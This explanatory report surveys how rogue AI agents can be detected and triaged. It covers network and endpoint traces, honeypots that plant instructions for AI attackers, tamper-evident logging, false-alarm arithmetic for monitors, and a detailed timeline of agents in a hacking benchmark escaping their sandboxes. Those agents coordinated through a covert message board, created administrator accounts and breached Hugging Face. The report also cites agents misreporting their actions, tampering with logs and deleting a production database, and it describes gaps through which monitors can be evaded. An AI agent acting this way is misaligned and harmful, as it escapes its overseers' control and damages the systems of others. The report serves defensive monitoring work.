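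Bollinger and colleagues work with two threat models. In one, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money, which leaves traces because it has to deal with the outside world. In the other, which they call institutional compromise, an organisation gives an agent wide access and the agent drifts away from what its operators want. Their example is a military logistics system that reroutes supplies based on its own assessment of threats and gives its overseers plausible explanations. The system uses only the access it was given, so there is no break-in to detect. An outsider might notice that purchases had shifted toward fewer suppliers, but only someone inside could compare the system's decisions with its orders. Bollinger and colleagues consider this case more urgent because it requires no capability that AI systems lack today.

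They list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility and for value to a detector:

| Feasibility | Value | Traces |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Transcripts that users report; output far more thorough or sophisticated than the task calls for |
| Medium | High | Traffic to inference providers; plausible explanations that conceal what a system is really doing |
| Low (high with regulatory access) | High | Unexpected outside connections or copies of the system |
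| High | Medium | Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings; public code repositories and leaked keys; AI incident databases |
| Medium | Medium | Vendors' security standing; habits in how agents set up infrastructure; odd chains of decisions |
| Medium | Low | Activity at a pace or for a length of time that no person could keep up |

These ratings are informed guesses. The infrastructure chapter rests on four interviews and the behaviour chapter on three, and Bollinger and colleagues say they have not validated the framework against real incidents. Some ratings look generous. For example, the experts interviewed on behaviour agreed that excessive thoroughness was a good indicator of an autonomous AI, and one described an AI disguising an entire codebase where a human attacker would disguise a single function. But an observer has to know the task to judge whether an output exceeds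 it, and an outsider usually doesn't.

How much an outsider can see also depends on how the agent is deployed, and the study distinguishes four configurations. Outsiders can see almost nothing of an agent that a company hosts in its own cloud environment unless something leaks. If the agent is part of a vendor's product, each client sees a filtered record of its own use, and only the vendor can spot a pattern across hundreds of clients. A hybrid agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, acts on a local machine but relies on a model in the cloud for its reasoning, so it leaves file and process records on the machine and connections on the network. The external traces of an agent that runs entirely on its operator's hardware are "close to zero".

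### The inference chokepoint

Frontier models need large clusters that only a few companies run, so an agent that relies on such a model must contact one of these inference providers at every step of its reasoning, however well it disguises everything else. The cybersecurity director therefore called monitoring traffic to the providers' addresses "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". Bollinger and colleagues adopt this claim, the boldest in their study, as one of their main findings, although the phrase comes from a single interviewee.

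Monitoring connections to model providers works well on machines that have no reason to use a language model. If a hospital's billing server starts contacting a provider every few seconds, a fixed rule that checks connections against a list of addresses can raise an alert. At a software company, such connections are constant. Bollinger and colleagues accept that volume alone is not a reliable signal there, and that only unusual scale or timing would stand out.

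It is also unclear who would do the monitoring. The study presents the chokepoint as an open-source signal, but an outsider cannot watch the connections leaving someone else's network. The network's owner and its internet provider can, and the model provider can see the connections arrive. Elsewhere the study describes this kind of monitoring as close to signals intelligence, which seems more accurate.

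An agent can also reach a model through a less obvious intermediary. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes aggregators that resell many companies' models, and relays that offer a provider's service under an unrelated name. Switching between them often requires changing only one setting. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a case from August 2026 in which somebody added a decoy model server, which researchers had put on the internet, to a supply of "free" models. The decoy then received a real coding agent's session, including its history, file listings and available tools. On the user's network, the agent's requests to the model would have gone to an address that wasn't on any list of model providers.

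Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. An agent that runs such a model locally sends no inference traffic, so it can't be detected at that chokepoint. Bollinger and colleagues reply that such agents are weak. A software engineer told them that models on consumer hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push serious work toward the cloud.

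That reply covers laptops, but not a server with eight GPUs, which many companies own and anyone can rent. By the director's own estimate, such a server is enough for a capable model. An agent running there still needs hardware, so the evidence would be in the computing layer, with whoever owns or rents out the server. The models most open to misuse are also easy to run this way. Bollinger and colleagues cite an analysis of 8,608 repositories of open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safety training. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe prompts, compared with 19.2% for the originals, and had been downloaded 43.1 million times. So the chokepoint is a good way to find agents that depend on commercial models, and the model provider is in the best position to use it.

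### Should a detector look for AI at all?

The interviewees disagreed about what a detector should look for. A security engineer described years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically and concluded that "we never really succeeded at that". Signatures that people wrote for known threats had worked better. But in the interviews on behaviour, an AI safety researcher called anomaly detection the best available approach to threats nobody has seen before.

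The engineer's experience fits Sommer and Paxson's case against broad anomaly detectors. But signatures for rogue AI are hard to write, because in June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed loss-of-control incident to base one on. They also note that security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI, so existing examples may be hard to find.

A software engineer who builds AI products went further than the other sceptic and rejected the search for AI-specific traces altogether. The engineer argued that agents use the same browsers, devices and accounts as people, so "it will be futile to try and determine the differences between them". The engineer advised defending against agents as one would against human intruders and judging them by what they produce. The three experts on behaviour partly agreed, as they all distrusted timing as a clue because an agent can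 work office hours and pause between steps.

A monitor for rogue activity has to decide whether somebody authorised an action, and it can usually do so without knowing whether an agent or a person carried it out. An unauthorised export of customer data deserves an alert in either case. Knowing that an AI was responsible helps afterwards, when responders want to find the agent's other copies or ask its provider to cut it off. It matters from the start only when a rule applies specifically to AI, as when a company forbids agents it has not approved.

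### Finding unapproved agents on a laptop

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, which looks for AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without their employer's approval. Most of these employees mean well, and the agents may be doing exactly what they were asked to do. But an agent that can run commands has the same access to company files as the person who started it.

Canale and Soulis explain that a detector can't distinguish an agent from an ordinary script that does the same things if it uses only behaviour, such as the processes a program starts and the timing of its connections. They call such a pair "behavioural twins". The twins differ only in the identities involved, such as the name of the service each one contacts, because the agent contacts a model and the script contacts a software library. A detector that looks for programs that keep a connection open to a remote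 service and run commands in between must therefore either miss the agent or flag the script.

Agent Detector therefore checks identity first. Once an hour, it reads the list of running processes, their network connections, the computer's cache of recent DNS lookups, and traces of installed software. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services. If a process is connected to a known model service and has also started a command shell, the detector reports a probable agent. The user then has to acknowledge a notice, but the detector doesn't block anything, and it doesn't read prompts or files. A scan takes about 0.15 seconds.

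Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which behaved like agents. They ran the test five times. Searching for the names of known AI programs found none of the agents, because they were home-made scripts. One behaviour-based rule caught nine agents and another caught ten, but each also flagged four harmless workloads, including the three that behaved like agents. Agent Detector caught all 12 agents in most runs and flagged no harmless workloads.

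Canale and Soulis warn that these scores overstate their tool's performance. They had corrected the tool after seeing some of the test cases, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents caught runs from 74% to 100%.

An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that holds one connection open for hours, and repeating the scan would not help. Many model services share their network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector can identify them only while the DNS lookup is still in the computer's cache. In a further experiment, Canale and Soulis left 12 agents connected to such services for six minutes, and after 295 seconds the detector could no longer identify any of the connections.

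An agent that connects only now and then is easier to catch. One such agent used a service with its own published addresses and showed up in 15 of 40 scans (37.5%) at random moments. If it worked an eight-hour day and each hourly scan independently had the same chance of catching it, the probability that at least one scan would catch it is 1 − 0.625⁸ ≈ 98%.

The detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one that used an unlisted relay, and one inside a virtual Linux machine on the same laptop. It was not designed to catch deliberate hiding by someone with administrator rights. For short-lived agents, Canale and Soulis suggest continuous logging, with a rule that fires when a process looks up a model service and then starts a shell. They did not test this, but it would address the timing problem with more data and another fixed rule. It would not help with the unlisted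 relay, which someone would still have to discover and add to the catalogue.

### Decoys

Decoys need no baseline of normal activity. A *honeypot* is a fake server or service that exists to attract intruders, and a *decoy credential* is a fake key or password left where an intruder might find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use either, so one attempt is enough for an alert. Legitimate software, such as a backup program, may still read the file containing a fake key, so alerting on attempts to log in with the key produces fewer false alarms than alerting on attempts to read the file.

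Decoy credentials are particularly well suited to detecting rogue AI activity because they work whatever the agent's intent. An agent doing an ordinary task may find a decoy key, judge it useful and try it without any hostile instruction. This is still rogue activity, since nobody authorised the agent to use that key, and its use alerts the organisation that planted it. Decoys will not detect an agent that misuses only its own legitimate access.

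Automated scripts attack honeypots on the public internet all day, which makes it hard to pick out AI agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024), of the nonprofit Palisade Research, tried to do so with fake servers that accept remote logins. They hid instructions for language models in the welcome message, the output of common commands and some of the files. Simple scripts can't understand these instructions, and people need time to read them and type a reply, whereas the GPT-4o agents the researchers had tested usually answered within 1.7 seconds. They therefore classified an attacker that followed the instructions as a potential AI agent, and as a confirmed one if it also answered quickly.

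In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands and was probably a person who happened to comply. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, showed 16,629,593 interactions in December 2025, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents.

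These figures show that AI agents were attacking public servers by then, but they don't reliably indicate how many. The test would classify an agent that ignores instructions hidden in untrusted text as a script, and a model that takes ten seconds to answer as a person. The servers also covered only one type of service at a small number of addresses. Other researchers have tried the same idea on websites. According to daily.dev's summary, *Catching AI red teamers in the wild using reverse prompt injection*, a decoy site received 58 requests in 19 minutes from what appeared to be an AI agent, which picked out fake credentials from comments in the page's code. The summary gives no independent confirmation.

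Most defenders don't need to determine right away whether a visitor is an AI, because an alert from a decoy inside a private network deserves investigation either way.

### Records that the agent cannot rewrite

All of this assumes that the records are accurate, but some agents in the 2026 incidents tried to tamper with theirs. A monitor can compare an agent's log with a second record, and can also use logs in which any later change is detectable.

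He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, describe one way to do this. Their system collects records in numbered batches and links the batches with a hash function H, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. In simplified form, the fingerprint of batch n is

r_n = H(r_{n−1} ‖ n ‖ R_n),

where R_n is the batch's records and ‖ joins pieces of data together. If someone alters a record in batch 40, r_40 changes and no longer matches the value that went into batch 41. An intruder could try to recompute every later fingerprint, but the component that produces the records also signs each one with a private key, which the intruder would need as well.

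Deleting the most recent batches is harder to detect, because the ones that remain still fit together. The system described by He and Yu therefore regularly sends the latest batch number and fingerprint to a separate store. If the log ends at batch 90 and the separate store has a record of batch 100, ten batches are missing. Before anyone uses the records, a program checks the chain and labels the requested period as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap. The system detected every alteration in 500 trials with altered storage.

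The label is useful even when nothing seems wrong. A quiet log might mean that nothing happened or that records were lost, and a detector can't distinguish the two from the log alone. A complete chain rules out the loss of records after the system accepted them, but it doesn't rule out activity that the sensors never covered.

He and Yu designed the system to supply records to AI agents that run computer systems, but the same chain would also work for recording what agents do. Their guarantee does not cover a compromised machine that produces false records, a stolen signing key, or an event that a program leaves out before recording. An agent that controls the signing component can sign false records, so that component should run somewhere the agent has no control over, such as the provider's side of an API or the operating system's kernel, the core that handles every program's access to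 files and the network. Bollinger and colleagues note that kernel-level records resist tampering even when an agent changes its own logs.

An agent with administrator rights might still switch the sensor off, but it can't easily hide this if the sensor is supposed to report to another machine on a schedule. Canale and Soulis apply this idea in Agent Detector, which writes a summary after every scan, even if it found nothing, so a missing summary reveals that someone has removed or broken the detector.

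## How many alerts are false, and can people review them in time?

Complete and trustworthy records are of little use if a monitor raises more alerts than people can read. Harmless sessions vastly outnumber rogue ones, so most alerts can be false even if the detector is accurate. The number of false alerts largely determines how many reviewers a monitor needs. Review must also be fast, because an agent can do damage while a correct alert waits for review.

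### The base rate

Let π be the share of sessions that are rogue, d the share of rogue sessions that a detector flags, and f its false-positive rate. Out of N sessions, the detector raises Nπd true alerts and N(1 − π)f false ones on average. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives Bayes' rule for precision:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this formula to computer security. The fallacy is ignoring π. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber the sick.

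Axelsson then imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave about ten records each. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them hostile. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alerts are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alerts a day and only 2% of its alerts are real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He doubted that even detectors based on written rules could keep false alarms to one per 100,000 events while catching at least half of the intrusions.

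The problem can be worse on a large AI platform. In a hypothetical example, a platform runs 10 million agent sessions a day, and 10 of them are rogue. Its detector flags 99% of rogue sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises, on average, 9.9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a thousand is real. If a person needs ten minutes to judge an alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 1,668 hours, which is a full eight-hour day for 209 reviewers. Each reviewer would see a real alert about once in 21 working days.

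Catching more of the rogue sessions would hardly change this. Detecting every one would add only one true alert every ten days, while halving the false-positive rate would halve the number of reviewers needed. Skynet, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built for groups of agents, wrongly flagged 0.89% of harmless runs. That is good for a research system, but the same rate on this platform would produce 89,000 false alerts a day.

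### Reading each alert twice

A common remedy is a second, slower detector that rereads whatever the first one flagged. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 9.4 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises to about 9%. Reviewing them takes three people instead of 209. But the monitor now misses about four rogue sessions a week, up from fewer than one with the first detector alone.

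The gain is easier to follow in odds. Each stage multiplies the odds that a session is rogue by its detection rate divided by its false-positive rate:

odds after both stages = π/(1 − π) × d₁/f₁ × d₂/f₂ ≈ 0.000001 × 990 × 95 ≈ 0.094,

or about 9 real alerts for every 100 false ones. Two stages that are each fairly ordinary can therefore do what neither could do alone. Together they wrongly flag one harmless session in 100,000, which is the rate Axelsson asked for. Precision is still well below his two-thirds because rogue sessions are 20 times rarer in this example than intrusions were in his.

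The multiplication works only if d₂ and f₂ hold for the sessions that the first stage flagged. A second stage might wrongly keep 1% of ordinary sessions but far more of the flagged ones, because both stages may make the same mistakes. Suppose that a tenth of the 10,000 false alerts come from authorised security tests, and that the second stage wrongly keeps half of these. Those 500, plus 1% of the other 9,000, make 590 false alerts. Precision drops to 1.6%, and the monitor needs 13 reviewers instead of three. A third stage that read the same text in the same way would probably keep many of the same 500.

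In the extreme case, the second stage is the same model with the same prompt, and it removes almost no false alerts. Engineers wouldn't notice this if they tested the second stage on a random sample of sessions, so they should test it on sessions the first stage flagged. They can also make its mistakes less similar to the first stage's by giving it different information, such as the user's role or the permission behind a task.

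### What working monitors flag

The data company Snowflake tested a detector on records of its own agents. Its staff reviewed 610 flagged sessions and confirmed 21 detections, or 3.4%. Two more were candidates and 26 needed more context. The other 561 were authorised engineering and security work, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting and defensive security reviews. This work involves many of the same steps as an attack. Even if all 28 unresolved cases were real, only 8% of the flagged sessions would be true detections.

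Snowflake warns that these figures do not measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector selected the sessions. They also do not show how many rogue sessions the detector missed. They do show what the false alerts had in common, and Snowflake found that a model's confidence was a poor substitute for context.

In another version of its post, Snowflake describes a two-stage system that supplies some of that context. A cheap model screens every session, and a stronger model examines the flagged ones using information such as the user's role and authorised scope. Snowflake tested the system on about 6,000 sessions from its own penetration testers, who attack systems with permission. The detector initially found risky activity by every tester, but raised no alerts once it took the scope of their work into account. This is good evidence that the right information can remove false alerts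 that a closer reading of the same session would not. The scope records also become critical, because a broad permission to test could lead the system to dismiss alerts about an agent that had gone beyond its instructions.

A second trial covered about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff. The system flagged three people, and further analysis confirmed one case of rogue activity, in which an agent had terminated a process across all the users of a cloud workspace. The other two people had been doing software development that resembled mapping a network. One in three is far better than 3.4%, but Snowflake counted people here instead of sessions, and three cases are too few to establish a rate. To look for missed cases, Snowflake had three models independently review every session, including those the system had cleared, and people reviewed the sessions on which the models disagreed. A rogue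 session that all three models missed would still have gone unnoticed.

Snowflake now checks about 18,000 sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That is at most 36 alerts a day, which one person could review in six hours at ten minutes each. The same flag rate on the hypothetical platform would produce up to 20,000 alerts a day.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection also checks activity in stages, but starts with statistics. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a light first pass scans all traffic for unusual sessions, and a language model then examines those in depth. A third layer checks individual tool calls if a case needs a closer look. In Google's example, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until the agent has retrieved the whole catalogue. No step causes an error or breaks an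 explicit policy. The first pass flags the session for its number of repeated calls, and the language model classifies it as systematic scraping and reports it as Critical, with a probability of 95%.

The first stage counts calls and the second uses a language model to read the conversation, so they should share fewer mistakes than two language models would. Whether the requests in the example are suspicious still depends on context, because an employee doing a stocktake might make exactly the same ones. The first stage also limits what the system can find, since a rogue session with ordinary statistics might never reach the language model.

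OpenAI took a more expensive approach with its staff's coding agents. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that a strong language model read the full record of each session, including the agent's reasoning, and rated its severity within 30 minutes of the session's end. The model reviewed tens of millions of sessions over about five months. Roughly 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to people, and none reached the highest level. A small team can handle that load, which is about seven alerts a day. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people saw no more than about one session in 20,000.

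The short queue depends on OpenAI's severity threshold. Shapiro lists agents working around restrictions and agents misreporting their actions among the "common" behaviours, which OpenAI defines as less than 1% of traffic. Even 0.1% of 20 million sessions would be 20,000 sessions. Presumably, most such cases did not go to people. That may be sensible if the harm was small, but it means that much of the triage depends on the model's severity rating. Many of the 1,000 alerts also came from OpenAI's own tests, so the monitor's precision can't be calculated from these figures.

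The number of misses is also uncertain. OpenAI says, according to IT Brief UK, that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had separately reported, and others they had not. But employees tend to report obvious cases, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet say how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic.

By October 2026 OpenAI had added more layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. The probes are lightweight classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, which only someone running the model can record. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. For the most advanced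 training runs and internal coding agents, OpenAI skips the probes and goes straight to the model-based reviewer.

OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, so it can estimate how much they miss. If the first detector on the invented platform caught only 70% of rogue sessions, it would miss three a day, and a 5% sample would include one of these about once a week. To find it, a reader would have to check half a million cleared sessions a day, and wrongly flagging one in 10,000 would add 50 false alerts a day. Random checks are therefore good for noticing that a detector has become unreliable, but they find few of the individual sessions it misses.

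Most of these stages can be fixed classifiers, although the investigative agent chooses what to look at next. At these volumes, false alerts make automated reading necessary in practice, but they don't by themselves require a system that plans.

### When reviewers stop believing the alerts

The arithmetic so far includes the ten minutes a reviewer spends on each alert but not the reviewer's mistakes, which are probably more likely after a long run of false alerts. If reviewers on the invented platform wrongly dismissed one true alert in ten, the two-stage monitor would catch about 85% of rogue sessions instead of 94%.

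For the journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer tolerates, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms are false. Axelsson thought security officers could lose faith even if they had time to investigate every alert, because a high share of false alarms teaches people that alerts don't matter. He also recalled old advice that attackers should try to get past an alarm system during normal working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are less likely to react if it goes off.

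By that standard, a precision of 9% is very poor. The comparison may be too harsh, because an alarm interrupts a control-room operator's other work, while a full-time reviewer expects to dismiss most alerts. Still, someone who sees one real alert in a thousand probably doesn't read the thousandth as carefully as the first. A monitor's owner therefore needs to know how carefully reviewers read as well as how many there are, and could measure this by mixing known rogue sessions into the queue and recording how many the reviewers catch.

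Language models can add to the false alerts if their owners judge them mainly by what they catch. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors found about 98% of cases of reward hacking, where an agent games its score instead of doing the task. They also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only about 40% of their alerts were correct. OpenTools expects that volume to overwhelm human reviewers at scale. The same detectors would have a lower share of correct alerts where the behaviour is rarer than in the study.

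### How early does a monitor notice?

Precision and detection rates do not show whether an alert arrived in time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures this. Language models wrote its runs of a coding agent, based on 127 incident patterns, some of which the researchers had observed in real deployments. The runs come in pairs with the same task. In one run the agent does its job, and in the other it departs from the job at a marked step, for example by copying secrets to an outside address. Detectors read each step before it takes effect, and only a detector's first flag in a run counts.

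The main measure is the early intervention rate. If s_r is the first rogue step and s_d is the step that the detector flags, it is the share of caught rogue runs for which

s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3.

A flag before s_r earns no credit because nothing has gone wrong yet. The second measure, the intervention gap, is the average of s_d − s_r, so a negative value means the detector tends to fire too soon. The third measure considers only alerts at or after s_r and is the share of the text after the departure whose consequences an alert could still prevent.

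Felicia and colleagues tested four detectors on 108 rogue and 108 harmless runs that they had kept apart from development:

| Detector | Rogue runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Average gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 |
| Rules in 23 policy categories | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 |
| Language model with a fixed prompt | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 |
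| Patterns first, language model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 |

The text patterns did no better than chance on timing, since flagging every run at a random step would give an early intervention rate of 0.24. They caught most of the rogue runs mainly by flagging something harmless earlier. The language model usually flagged the exact step where the agent departed from its task, and its alerts could have prevented about 91% of what followed. Its early intervention rate was lowest for unauthorised increases in an agent's own permissions (0.72) and for data theft (0.78).

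Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to real-time oversight, but one set of patterns is too little evidence for such a broad claim. Counting only the first flag also penalises a noisy detector heavily, because a reviewer might dismiss an early false alert and the same patterns might fire again at the rogue step. Still, nobody could run a monitor that flagged 78% of harmless runs. The better detector here is also a fixed classifier, so the result supports replacing simple patterns with a more sophisticated detector but gives no reason to replace them with an agent.

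The combined detector did worse than the language model alone on every measure except cost. When pattern matching in the first stage gave a high-confidence result, the detector cleared the step or raised an alert without using the language model. This happened for about three-quarters of the steps, so the language model could not correct any mistakes made on them. In the invented example, the second stage reads every alert before a person does, so it can catch false alerts, but nothing in that design recovers a rogue session that the first stage wrongly clears.

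These numbers may not carry over to real traffic. Language models wrote all the runs, which are tidier than real logs and at most 20 steps long. On the larger development set, the same language-model detector caught only about 62% of rogue runs and flagged 36.4% of harmless ones. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to harmless runs that came from the same templates as the detection patterns, but such a large difference between two synthetic sets is a reason for caution. They also had three security engineers read 100 rogue runs, and their consensus reached an early intervention rate of 0.92. That sample contained no harmless runs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms people would have raised.

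The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common rogue runs are. In the full test set, 8.1% of runs are rogue, and Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of the language model's alerts would be real at that rate. On a platform where one session in a million is rogue, about one in 59,000 of the same detector's alerts would be real. A test with 108 harmless runs cannot show that a detector is good enough for such a platform. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

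### From steps to minutes

No person can review an alert within half a minute, and an agent that takes a step every ten seconds completes three steps in that time. In a September 2026 incident, a model in training reached the live internet without permission. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is very quick for a person, but at the same rate of one step every ten seconds, the model would have taken another 18 steps before the review began.

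Whether 18 minutes is fast enough depends on what the agent is doing. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, through its new monitor. According to Business Today, the monitor would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. That was more than 30 hours before the breach itself, so even a slow team would have had time to act. The replay is a favourable test, however, because OpenAI strengthened the monitor after the incident and knew what the monitor should find. Other harms happen faster. Felicia and colleagues cite a coding assistant that wiped a startup's production database in July 2025 during what should have been a routine migration, and a deletion can finish before any reviewer opens the alert.

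Part of the delay is the wait before the monitor reads the records. OpenAI's earlier monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, so an agent that worked all day could do a lot before its review began. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI now checks its internal coding agents and most advanced training runs at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. It is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. With checks 30 minutes apart, a rogue step taken at a random moment would wait 15 minutes on average before the monitor read it, plus however long the review takes.

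Alerts then have to wait for a person. Suppose that the 109 daily alerts of the invented two-stage monitor arrive at random around the clock, and that review times vary randomly around an average of ten minutes. One reviewer on duty at all hours would be busy a share ρ = 0.76 of the time. With exponentially distributed review times, the average wait is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × 10 minutes ≈ 32 minutes.

With two reviewers on duty, the average wait falls below two minutes. But keeping two on duty at all hours takes six reviewers a day working eight-hour shifts, twice the three needed if speed doesn't matter. Getting quick answers therefore means paying people to be idle much of the time. Alerts also tend to come in bursts, for instance when a faulty update affects thousands of agents at once, and waits are then longer than this formula predicts.

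The alternative is to stop the agent before a person reviews the alert. According to Help Net Security, Google's detector runs outside the live path, so it does not delay the request it is analysing, but an application can be set to block later tool calls if a finding exceeds chosen limits for severity and probability. This fixed rule acts without waiting for a reviewer, but it cannot stop the step that caused the alert.

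OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for long-running agents that can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user often knows what the agent was supposed to do, and many users share the reviewing instead of one team. User review suits cases where an agent exceeds a legitimate request. It would not work if the user had asked for the harmful action, and some users will probably approve anything that gets their work moving again.

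Pausing a session also means that a false alert stops someone's work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and then tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. When it replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. On the invented platform, pausing at every first-stage alert would interrupt about 10,000 harmless sessions a day, compared with 100 if sessions were paused only after the second stage. A monitor could pause immediately only for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, and have the second stage check the rest before interrupting anyone.

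If no alert comes in time, people have to search the records afterwards. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is reviewing vast amounts of data to find out how far its agents' unauthorised access extended, at a reported cost of more than $500,000 a day.

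## What have real incidents shown about detection and triage?

The best-documented case of rogue AI activity is the breach of Hugging Face from July 11 to July 13, 2026. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to measure how well its models could attack software. Some of the models, running as agents, reached the internet without permission, looked for ways to cheat, and broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI learned of its role only on July 20. But its staff or monitoring tools had noticed related activity three times before the breach, and each time the agents' work continued or soon resumed.

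OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the times of many events to the minute. With these times, we can ask at each warning whether a better detector, a firmer rule for escalating alerts or an autonomous investigator would have changed the outcome.

### Three warnings before the breach

OpenAI kept the agents in separate closed environments but let them download software from a shared package server. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent messaging other agents through this server. The first message dated from May 12. The team also saw some unauthorized internet access. OpenAI describes no escalation at this stage and concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

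A fixed detector could have found the messages two weeks sooner. The agents needed to read from the server but had little reason to write to it, so a rule that fires when an agent writes a file there would have caught the first message. The rule would be practical only if ordinary jobs rarely write to the server. But people knew about the messages by May 26 without any alert, and the problem seems to have been that nobody was responsible for deciding what they meant. An autonomous investigator could have made the report more alarming by tracing the messages back to May 12 and counting the agents involved, but someone would still have had to act on it.

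On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services answer. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also found that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.

The detector had worked, and so had much of the investigation. The decision is easier to understand because the agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills, where a port sweep looks ordinary. Snowflake's reviewers faced the same difficulty with security staff whose authorised work resembled an attack. But the agents' exercises did not require a message board. If OpenAI had told staff to escalate any unauthorised communication between agents, the responders' findings would have required escalation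 two weeks before the breach.

OpenAI's responders also missed two administrator accounts that agents had created on the package server on the evening of June 26, and found evidence of them only on July 5. An investigator who kept searching after explaining the port sweep might have found the accounts on June 27, and an AI investigator would not have needed to move on to the next alert. However, a fixed rule that reports every new administrator account would probably have found them within minutes. Such a rule would produce few alerts, because few administrator accounts are created on a package server in a normal week.

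The third warning came late on July 4, when the server stopped working because the agents were using it so heavily. A monitoring alert followed on July 5. This time, responders recognised that agents had gained administrator-level control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running about five and a half hours after they opened the incident, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7.

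The response to the compromised server was quick, but it did not take into account what the on-call staff had learned eight days earlier. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered. They seem to have treated the problem as a server that needed repair. A case file linking the July alert to the June one would have put both findings in front of the same people. Any ticketing system can make this link by matching the server and test names.

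The rebuilt server soon produced another possible signal. On July 6, it rejected three requests for outside addresses, and 35 hours later a request succeeded. Engineers may have made the first three while testing the repair. If they didn't, the requests deserved an alert, because a server that had just been compromised and repaired should normally receive almost no such requests.

### Two weeks without an alert

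OpenAI's timeline shows no further alert until July 19. In between, the agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, set up a new message board and carried out the breach. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13, an average of over 500 an hour.

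The failure in these two weeks was in detection. OpenAI already ran a monitor on its staff's coding agents that read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but had mostly not applied it to research tests. Extending it to those tests would have helped, as might a simple count of new entries on the package server, and neither requires a monitor that plans.

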